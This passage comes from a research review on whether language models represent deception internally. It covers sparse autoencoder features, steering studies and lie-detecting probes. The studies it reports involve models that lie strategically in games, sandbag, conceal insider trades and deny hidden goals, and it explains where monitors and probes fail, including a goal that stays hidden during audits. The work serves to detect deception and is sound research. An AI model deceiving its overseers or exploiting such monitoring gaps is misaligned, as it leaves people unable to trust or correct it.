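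Emergence misattribution is the error of assuming that the model devised a deceptive strategy on its own. Spelling out the strategy in the prompt, rather than giving only a goal and a reason to conceal, raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Models may still be able to devise such strategies, and anything the prompt leaves out could come from training data. Shkolnikov argues that no experiment has shown a deceptive goal to be the model's own. This matters for claims about agency but less for steering, because a direction that suppresses a deceptive strategy is equally useful whether or not the model devised the strategy.

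### Behavioural and strategic deception

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, place deception on a scale according to how far it serves a goal. Suppose a model tells a user that a supplement is backed by strong clinical evidence. The model may lack accurate information, it may be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may be trying to keep the user engaged. In the first two cases, the claim is behavioural deception, a side effect of training. Calling it strategic deception requires evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the user as a means to it, and chooses the output for that reason. Sycophancy is probably behavioural in most current models, but it would be strategic in a model that flatters people because it expects better ratings.

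In both kinds of deception, the model may represent the truth while stating something false. Shi and colleagues expect that in strategic deception the model also represents what the recipient believes and what it stands to gain by misleading them. A direction that captures only the gap between the truth and the model's output would not distinguish the two kinds.

Some researchers define deception broadly, as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whatever the cause. This definition covers both invented citations and planned betrayals, and it would be surprising if one direction represented all of it. Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the narrower category of strategic deception. Shi and colleagues list the original insider-trading experiment and "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when a trigger appears, as documented cases. Smith and colleagues suspect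 that the trading may be role-play and the sleeper agents' behaviour a conditioned reflex.

Existing data are also skewed towards fabrication. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test it, while nine test omission and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. A "deception direction" computed from typical data could therefore mainly represent fabrication.

### Whether control requires a tidy concept

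Despite these arguments, researchers can still add a direction and observe its effect. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared deception on instruction with deception that arose from an incentive alone, in Llama-3.1-70B. During the answer, the directions for the two kinds of deception overlapped only partly, with cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 by chance. Directions computed at the last token of the prompt were the most effective for steering, even though a probe for uninstructed deception did little better than guessing there. A direction can evidently change how deceptive the answers are without being a good indicator of deception. However, another language model scored those answers by their content, so the experiment measured how misleading they were, not the motives behind them.

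Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for deception detectors. The weak hope is that a detector helps as one tool among several, even if it picks up only something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that the model has no hidden goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach for current methods. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* similarly endorses probes for detecting jailbreaks, which are visible in the text, but not yet for detecting internal deception.

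Smith and colleagues suggest a test that avoids labelling individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them has access to the detector. If that model wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful, whatever it detects. The detector might have learned a quirk of the game, so the advantage would have to carry over to related games.

The conceptual problem therefore affects how results can be interpreted more than whether a method works. A developer who wants fewer misleading answers can count them with and without steering, whatever the direction is called. But that count can't show that the model has stopped scheming, or that the direction will work on other kinds of deception, since that depends on a shared mechanism. Smith and colleagues expect reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms by default. If they are right,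 a direction that works on ordinary false answers could still fail on strategic deception, for which researchers have the fewest agreed test examples.

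## How learned features split and merge at different levels of detail

A researcher computing a difference of means for deception must first decide which answers are deceptive. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from unlabelled text, which postpones the decision about what counts as deception until someone labels the features. If a model has a single internal unit for deception, the autoencoder might find it before anyone has defined the word, but the features it learns also depend on the size of its dictionary and on the training objective.

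### Training a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of levels, one for each feature, and the decoder uses those levels to rebuild the activation:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *f*₁ is the level of the first feature, *d*₁ is its direction, and *b* is a fixed offset. The encoder sets negative levels to zero, so a feature can be absent but can never be present by a negative amount. Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

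loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the activation levels. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction with an error of 0.5 and levels that add up to 3 has a loss of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A more accurate one with an error of 0.2 and levels that add up to 7 has a loss of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so training moves toward the first.

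The autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making its directions longer and its levels smaller. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Towards Monosemanticity* by giving every direction a length of 1. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a very small transformer. Some later designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features.

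The loss rewards short, accurate descriptions of activations and has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that people will also be able to understand these descriptions.

### Splitting and combining

Bricken and colleagues found features for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature. The dictionary with 4,096 had three: one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more. The researchers called this pattern "feature splitting".

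The narrower features have different effects on what the model writes next, so they are not just duplicates. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" more likely. A larger dictionary had a version for machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would yield an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, the choice of size would matter little. But they also found that features can merge as well as split as the dictionary grows, so a larger dictionary does not simply divide broad concepts into narrower ones.

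Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the conjecture by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If this improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

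A larger dictionary can learn combinations of concepts instead of breaking them down into their simplest parts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, each description needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features.

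To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke down an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, another language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the feature directions.

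Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder yields a complete set of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied only two small models, but the incentive to combine features comes from the training objective and should apply to larger models too. Researchers therefore can't use a sparse autoencoder to settle whether deception is a single thing inside a model. One autoencoder might have a feature for falsehood in general, while a larger autoencoder might have separate features for political lies, false excuses and fraud.

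### How a broad feature develops gaps

Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces. Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature survives and appears to work. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that absorption can occur whenever one concept implies another. Their example is the word "short", which always starts with S.

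Suppose the parent feature "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the child feature "short" has the direction (0, 1), so that an activation containing both is (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each rebuilds this as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and the levels add up to 2. A single feature of length 1 that points between them, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds it at a level of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the merged feature because the penalty on its level is smaller. The parent feature remains in the dictionary for inputs where the parent occurs alone, but the encoder learns to switch it off when the child is present.

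Merging the features lowers the average sparsity penalty only slightly. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always together with the parent. Separate features would give a penalty of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 per input, and the merged feature lowers this to about 0.27. In their proof, the merged direction can be longer than 1, and the penalty can then fall to 0.25. The trained autoencoder did learn a merged feature. Absorption also occurs in designs that limit the number of active features, because merging two features allows another to be active.

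The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One feature in a dictionary of about 16,000 looked like a detector for words starting with S, but it did not respond to "short". A linear probe could still read the first letter from the same activation, and the model could still spell the word. A feature for "short" was active instead. This feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's direction as the main feature, but its activation was about five times as high, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. After the probe's direction was removed from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect.

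The absorption rate measures how often this happens. Among words whose first letter the probe identified correctly, it is the fraction where every feature for that letter was inactive and one other feature was clearly responsible for the model's answer. Every dictionary tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and with the pressure for sparsity. The measure probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature is only weakened.

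Suppose a dictionary has a "dishonesty" feature and a narrower feature for "denies having made an error", and a model tells 100 lies, 30 of which are false denials of an error. This example is hypothetical, and no experiment has shown this particular case. If the narrower feature has absorbed those 30 cases, the dishonesty feature activates only on the other 70. A researcher who checks its label by reading the texts that activate it will find only lies, and won't see that a monitor based on it misses 30. Setting the dishonesty feature to zero would not change the false denials either, because it is already zero in those cases.

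Real denials are sometimes honest, which would probably make the absorption less severe. In another simulation, where the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature stayed active alongside the child, but at a level of 0.67 instead of 1. A monitor with a high threshold could still miss this weaker activation.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective to protect broad features in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They nest several dictionaries inside one another and train each to reconstruct the activation on its own. In their main experiment, the smallest dictionary contains the first 2,048 features, the next contains the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions. A small dictionary has little room for a separate feature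 for the word "short", so its "starts with S" feature has to cover that word as well.

On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 features active per token, they compared this design with a standard one:

| Measure | Standard design | Nested design |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

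The nested version also took about 50% longer to train. Its benefit extends beyond spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a standard dictionary of 1,000 features, the matching feature did not respond to either name. A nested dictionary with about 25,000 features kept the broad feature intact and had separate features for the names.

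*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels. Nesting may also work less well for abstract behaviours, because the innermost dictionary has room only for features that help reconstruct a great many activations. Dishonesty is a broad concept, but it may be too rare in ordinary text to be included. Bussmann and colleagues tested their features on spelling, professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, so their results leave this question open.

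### Features with abstract labels

Despite these problems, large dictionaries do contain features that seem to represent the behaviours safety researchers care about. Among the safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the ones for sycophancy included sycophantic praise, an empathetic "yeah, me too" and sarcastic praise. These already look like fragments of a broader concept, and sarcastic praise is arguably not sycophancy at all. (Steering experiments also find more than one direction for sycophancy.)

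United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* reports that when Templeton and colleagues raised the praise feature to five times its normal level, the model lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Raising the feature can therefore induce flattery, but the feature may not be involved when the model flatters someone without this intervention. The researchers warned against reading too much into such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

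The usual method of labelling features makes it easy to confuse the three. Researchers commonly have another language model write the labels, because there can be millions of features, too many for people to read through. Leask and colleagues, for instance, showed GPT-4o-mini texts that activated a feature to varying degrees and asked it to explain the feature. A feature that responds to novels about betrayal could be labelled "deception" even if it plays no part in the model's own lies.

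### Deception features during strategic lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested automatically labelled deception features on models that were lying. The study adapted a party game in which players secretly belong to one of two parties. The model played the hidden leader of the smaller party and won if the others elected it president. Each prompt contained a scripted history of five rounds and stopped in the sixth, just after two players demanded to know the candidate's party. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. All 38 models lied at least once, though the number of trials per model was as low as two, and Grok 3 lied in only two of ten.

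For Gemma 2, the researchers searched a public dictionary of about 16,000 features for terms such as "deception" and "manipulation". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, responded reliably.

Most surprisingly, a feature labelled "falsehoods in political speech" was also mostly inactive, although the main version of the game has a candidate making a false statement in a political speech. The feature may respond to text that mentions falsehoods, such as a news report about a dishonest politician, whereas a successful lie doesn't mention that it is false.

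For the steering test, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and a version of the game about snails and slugs, to avoid political bias. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, concealment and identity, on a scale from −1 (full suppression) to +1. Turning down a single deception feature never stopped the model from lying about its side. The model lied at both ends of the scale when they adjusted the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods". With the same tool, turning down features for a concrete concept, bananas, did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

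There were three partial exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text barely coherent. Turning up a feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "people falling for deception or trickery", the only label linked to inducing lies, could make the model lie in response to prompts that normally got honest answers. Neither label would have helped anyone predict these effects, because the first is about grammar and the second is about the victims of deception.

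This is a pilot study, and its failures have several possible explanations. The researchers chose features by their labels, so they may have missed the relevant ones. Several features may support the lie together, in which case suppressing one at a time would have little effect. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that strategic deception may be closely tied to the ability to play the game, so some of the settings that produced gibberish may have targeted the right features. The results on inactive features come from Gemma and the steering results from Llama, so neither model had both tests.

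The model was also prompted to play ruthlessly to win, so its lies could be seen as moves in a game. That makes the results weak evidence about scheming, but it does not justify the labels, because a feature that tracked the model's false statements should also respond to those made in a game.

### Deception features that did change answers

A study published a month later reached a more positive result with the same model and similar features. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) mainly studied why models sometimes claim to be conscious. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious and requested an honest answer. While it responded, they suppressed or amplified, together, two to four randomly chosen features labelled as related to deception or role-play.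 Over 50 trials per setting, its answers affirmed consciousness in 96% with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

The researchers repeated the steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models, to test whether the features related to honesty in general. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Suppression gave higher scores in 28 of the 29 categories that could be compared. Steering the same features made little difference to how the model handled violent, sexual or political requests, so it did not simply weaken the model's trained tendency to refuse.

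Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may lie on a general honesty axis. They reason that if the model's claims to be conscious were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have produced more of them. It produced fewer, so the denials might be the role-play. This argument depends on the features being labelled correctly, and the evidence for that is limited. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA usually repeats a popular mistake, which the model may believe or may be imitating, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model lies less. Comparing suppression with amplification also doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less truthful. Nobody has an independent way to tell whether the model is being honest when it claims to be conscious or when it denies it.

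Both studies steered a feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In Berg and colleagues' experiment, steering it alone strongly affected the model's claims about consciousness. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, steering it did not stop the model from lying about its side, even at a more extreme setting. The feature clearly has some influence on what the model asserts, but in the one test that involved strategic lies, its label would have misled an operator who expected steering to control them.

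### Using features without their labels

If the problem is the labels, the features might still be informative as a group. DeLeeuw and colleagues found some support for this in a second experiment, using the insider-trading scenario. They wrote 149 variations of the prompt and sorted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's responses by whether it made the trade, found a trade without making it, or did neither. They counted the last group, which was the largest, as refusals. They then compared each feature's average level when the model traded with its average level when the model refused.

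The two kinds of response formed separate groups in the plots for both dictionaries, one labelled and one unlabelled, with about 65,000 features each. The researchers see this as a sign that unlabelled features can reveal what labelled ones miss. But the features that differed most in the labelled dictionary were about quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, as one would expect if the plots separated answers that carry out a trade from answers that don't. Making the trade is illegal but is not itself a lie, and the comparison did not depend on whether the model later concealed its reasons. With so many features and only 149 prompts, some large differences will also arise by chance. A test on new prompts, with honest and dishonest accounts of the same trade, would be much more informative.

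Researchers could also take the difference between average activations on deceptive and honest answers, then use a sparse autoencoder to find which features make it up. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* explains why this gives misleading results. An autoencoder learns from ordinary activations, and a difference between two averages does not resemble one. Deceptive answers may also involve less of some feature than honest ones do, which makes that feature's contribution to the difference negative. The encoder cannot assign negative values, so it will leave that contribution out.

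## Whether a probe trained on one kind of lie detects another

Probes trained on labelled lies and honest answers usually do well on more lies of the same kind. A useful monitor would also have to catch kinds of lie that were not in its training data, and results on those range from near-perfect to worse than guessing.

### Training on instructions to lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known recipe for training a deception probe in February 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that each training example combines a simple fact with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers write the fact into the model's reply but leave off the end, so the model processes "The blue whale is the" under both instructions and never reaches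 "largest" or "smallest". Because the reply's wording is identical in both cases, the probe has to learn to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

The probe's training data contained no strategic lies, but the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 when models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe still caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold that would flag only 1% of ordinary chat answers.

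The share of lies caught at a fixed false-alarm rate matters more in practice than AUROC, because a monitor needs a threshold and most answers are honest. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 1,000 are lies. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flags 9,990 honest answers. If it catches 96% of the lies, about one flag in eleven is correct. At a 10% false-alarm rate, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct even if it caught every lie. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many with false-alarm rates too high to be usable.

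Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the figure of 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. With the correction, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme gap. A probe for Llama 3.3 70B, trained in a similar way, scored an AUROC of 0.936 on false claims not to know something, but caught none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold. The results differ because the AUROC compares these lies only with honest answers from the same test, while the threshold came from ordinary chat.

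The probe's false alarms give some idea of what it detects. Natarajan and colleagues found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about software problems in the 737 MAX. The prompt had told the model to protect Boeing's reputation as a spokesperson, even if that meant playing down some information. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

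### Results on other kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, allows a broader test. It contains 72,863 responses from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. The models produced the lies themselves, and a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing is pushing it to lie.

| Setting | How the model lies |
|---|---|
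| Instructed deception | It gives a false answer because the prompt tells it to |
| Convincing game | It tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
| Insider trading | It conceals the reason for a trade |
| Harm pressure, choice | It picks a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge |
| Harm pressure, knowledge report | It denies knowing the answer to such a question |
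| Gender secret | It denies knowing the user's gender, which it has learned in training |
| Soft trigger | It answers falsely when the prompt contains a trigger |

Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on pairs of instructions were close to chance on most of these datasets at the 1% threshold. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where guessing scores 0.5. For Llama's false denials of hazardous knowledge, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it wrongly scored the honest answer higher than the lie in 88% of pairs.

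Natarajan and colleagues tested the original method on ten datasets, using the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, and found an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on the convincing game, but only 0.518 on sandbagging, where the original probe had succeeded, and 0.374 on a dataset where the model was pressured to deny known facts.

They then trained 2,000 probes to find out why performance varied. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, while the layer, the facts used for training and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. So they wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and evasion. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, raised the average from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

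The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best-scoring probes using the test data. When they split each dataset in half, the probe that scored best on one half also scored best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Specialised probes therefore have a real advantage, but an operator can use it only if they know which kind of deception to expect.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) changed the type of probe and the lies used for training instead. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four of the benchmark's settings with a Mistral model. At the deeper of two layers, an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on the convincing game, 0.56 on the gender secret, 0.31 on harm-pressure choices and 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge. A probe that also used products of pairs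 of coordinates did no better overall. With a Gemma model, sparse autoencoder features worked about as well as ordinary activations, so they did not isolate deception either. Training on all three types of lie together never gave the best result.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid training on lies by having each model play a range of deceptive and honest characters, then computing the difference of means between the two groups. On Llama, the resulting direction averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for linear probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also beat those probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored 0.453 to their 0.559. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors the researchers compared, including this one, caught half the lies on any model.

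### Lies without an instruction to lie

In these experiments, researchers often told the models to lie or play a deceptive part. Luikham tested whether a probe trained on such instructed lies also detects spontaneous ones, which arise from an incentive alone. It had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous lies, close to the 0.981 of a probe trained on spontaneous lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the more obvious kind. Alternatively, the probe trained on instructed lies may have relied partly on the instruction itself.

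A probe trained on instructed lies to label each answer as honest, a fabrication or an omission correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Guessing would get about a third right. Instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama 3.1 70B seem to share a general signal for deception, but not signals for the type of deception.

Lies that come from a model's training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. Across 31 models, the detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. The researchers then tested the detectors on their 13 models with hidden behaviours, whose written reasoning shows that they hold the beliefs they deny.

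| Detector | AUROC on prompted lies | AUROC on trained lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The probe in the middle row is Cooney and colleagues' own. It reads the activation at the point where the model answers yes or no when asked whether it has just lied. The last detector asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses how strongly it leans towards each answer, rather than its activations. Another language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

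A follow-up test helped explain the drops. The researchers took a version of the model without the fine-tuning and instructed it to know the user's gender and deny it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy was still at chance, so it could not detect this type of secret even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that its difficulties came from how fine-tuning had changed the model.

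### Asking a model whether it lied

In August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues tested a detector they made by fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. Unlike a linear probe fitted to activations, this detector could use the whole network to answer.

The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. Models contradicted facts they had stated correctly elsewhere, underperformed on purpose, agreed with a user's mistaken opinion or gave misleading explanations of their own choices. To produce the misleading explanations, the researchers showed models multiple-choice examples in which the starred option was always right, then put a star next to one option in a new question. Some models followed the star to a wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star.

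The researchers trained the detector on half of the types of lie, using about 5,000 examples in each run. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than the same model without training. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

Transfer was better between lies that looked similar. Training on one form of sycophancy helped to detect other forms, and training on false denials of an ability helped to detect deliberate losses at chess, where a model also feigns inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help to detect lies in role-play.

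Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when prompted to judge the transcripts. Models generally did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves. Qwen's scores do not show that it can catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text, because some prompt formats included the instructions that had put the model in the transcript under pressure. In the debate setting, those instructions explicitly told it to lie. GPT-5 produced the final labels, so the scores also partly measure how far two language models agree about what counts as a lie.

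### Larger and more varied training data

The strongest positive evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. Almost all the falsehoods contradict something that the conversation has already established or that everyone knows, so the researchers could label them without working out what a particular model believes. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

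The researchers trained four types of probe on these data. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers, and the most complex is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. In many of the tests, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They measured deception as the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels out anything about the conversation that affects both scores equally.

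One test used software agents with an official task and a secret instruction to carry out a hidden one. The best probes detected steps towards the hidden task with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, while the best monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. For the largest Qwen model, the gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data. The harmless examples included steps the same agents took after receiving the secret instruction but before acting on it, so the probe was not merely detecting the instruction.

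Results kept improving with more data, up to the full training set. The type of probe mattered less. On most of the larger models, the four types scored within 0.05 of each other, but on Kimi K3 the linear probe scored 0.89 and the two most complex probes scored 0.98. Moustafa and colleagues may have seen no benefit from more complex probes because they sampled only 1,000 examples from their added dataset of lies.

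Other tests used lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the model types Cooney and colleagues had built, plus one of their own. On five of these eight models, the most complex probe distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from true denials of other goals with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. Its AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails at maths.

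These results are much better than those of the earlier probes on the same kinds of liar. However, the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had also flagged, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The probe's median AUROC across the eight models, 0.908, was also slightly below the 0.913 obtained by asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers.

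Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal when a business customer asked about it, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% when a free user asked. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, a probe used during an audit could miss a goal that becomes active only outside the audit.

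### A public contest between detectors

A competition in the summer of 2026 tested many detectors on unfamiliar lies. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams produced the datasets, and the organisers planned to rank entries by average AUROC on data competitors had not seen. Only one of the two tracks gave competitors access to the model's internals.

EleutherAI, one of 19 teams that submitted entries to the contest, reported results on the public validation data. The organisers' baseline probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64, while their baseline judge, a language model that reads the conversation, averaged 0.76. EleutherAI's method reached 0.926 without access to internals and 0.945 with it. The leading team, SAIN Groningen, reached about 0.95 without access and 0.97 with it. The internals added little, perhaps because a judge could check many of the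 lies against facts learned in training. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wider collection of lies, and each scored significantly below chance on at least one dataset.

Simple probes did better on the hidden test data. Al Zami and colleagues later ran their detectors on eight of the ten final datasets. An ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.784, which would have placed fifth among 30 published entries. Their direction based on role-play averaged 0.705, which would have placed eleventh. The winner of the track that allowed access to model internals had the suspect model judge its own transcript.

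### Surface cues, faulty labels or separate kinds of lie

A probe might fail on a new kind of lie because it learned something that merely accompanied the lies it was trained on, because some of the test labels are wrong, or because models represent different kinds of lie differently. A few experiments help distinguish these explanations.

Surface cues can make transfer look perfect. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that transferred between lies about geography, science and history without any ranking errors. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have detected the game prompt rather than deception.

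Wording could also explain the strangest result on Liars' Bench, the AUROC of 0.12 for denials of hazardous knowledge. In Llama's data, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that checking for a denial, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A detector that treated denials as a sign of honesty would therefore score 0.084. Moustafa and colleagues interpret similar scores as evidence that models represent fabrications and false denials in opposite ways, but a probe that responded only to the words "I do not know" could produce the same pattern.

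Al Zami and colleagues removed this cue by comparing only identically worded replies, "I do not know the answer." On Llama, their role-play direction scored 0.721, no better than the highest-scoring random directions, which reach about 0.733. They then built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, clearly above the random directions. It only just passed this test on Qwen and failed it on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

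So activations can contain information about a false denial that is not in its wording. It is less clear that this information is about lying, because the true and false denials answer different questions. EleutherAI made a similar set in which Gemma gave the same reply every time, and judges that saw only the text still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted which replies were false even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from similar text and tend to know the same things, so a direction that tracked only how familiar a question was might pass the test with identical replies.

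Faulty labels are a serious problem in some datasets. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's harm-pressure choices, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies. If a third of the supposed lies were honest, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.83, because it could not separate that third from the other honest choices. Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate probe within each dataset to estimate the best achievable performance. The probe reached at most 0.82 on harm-pressure choices, compared with at least 0.95 in the other three settings. The match with 0.83 may be a coincidence, since they used a different model, but label errors would produce this pattern.

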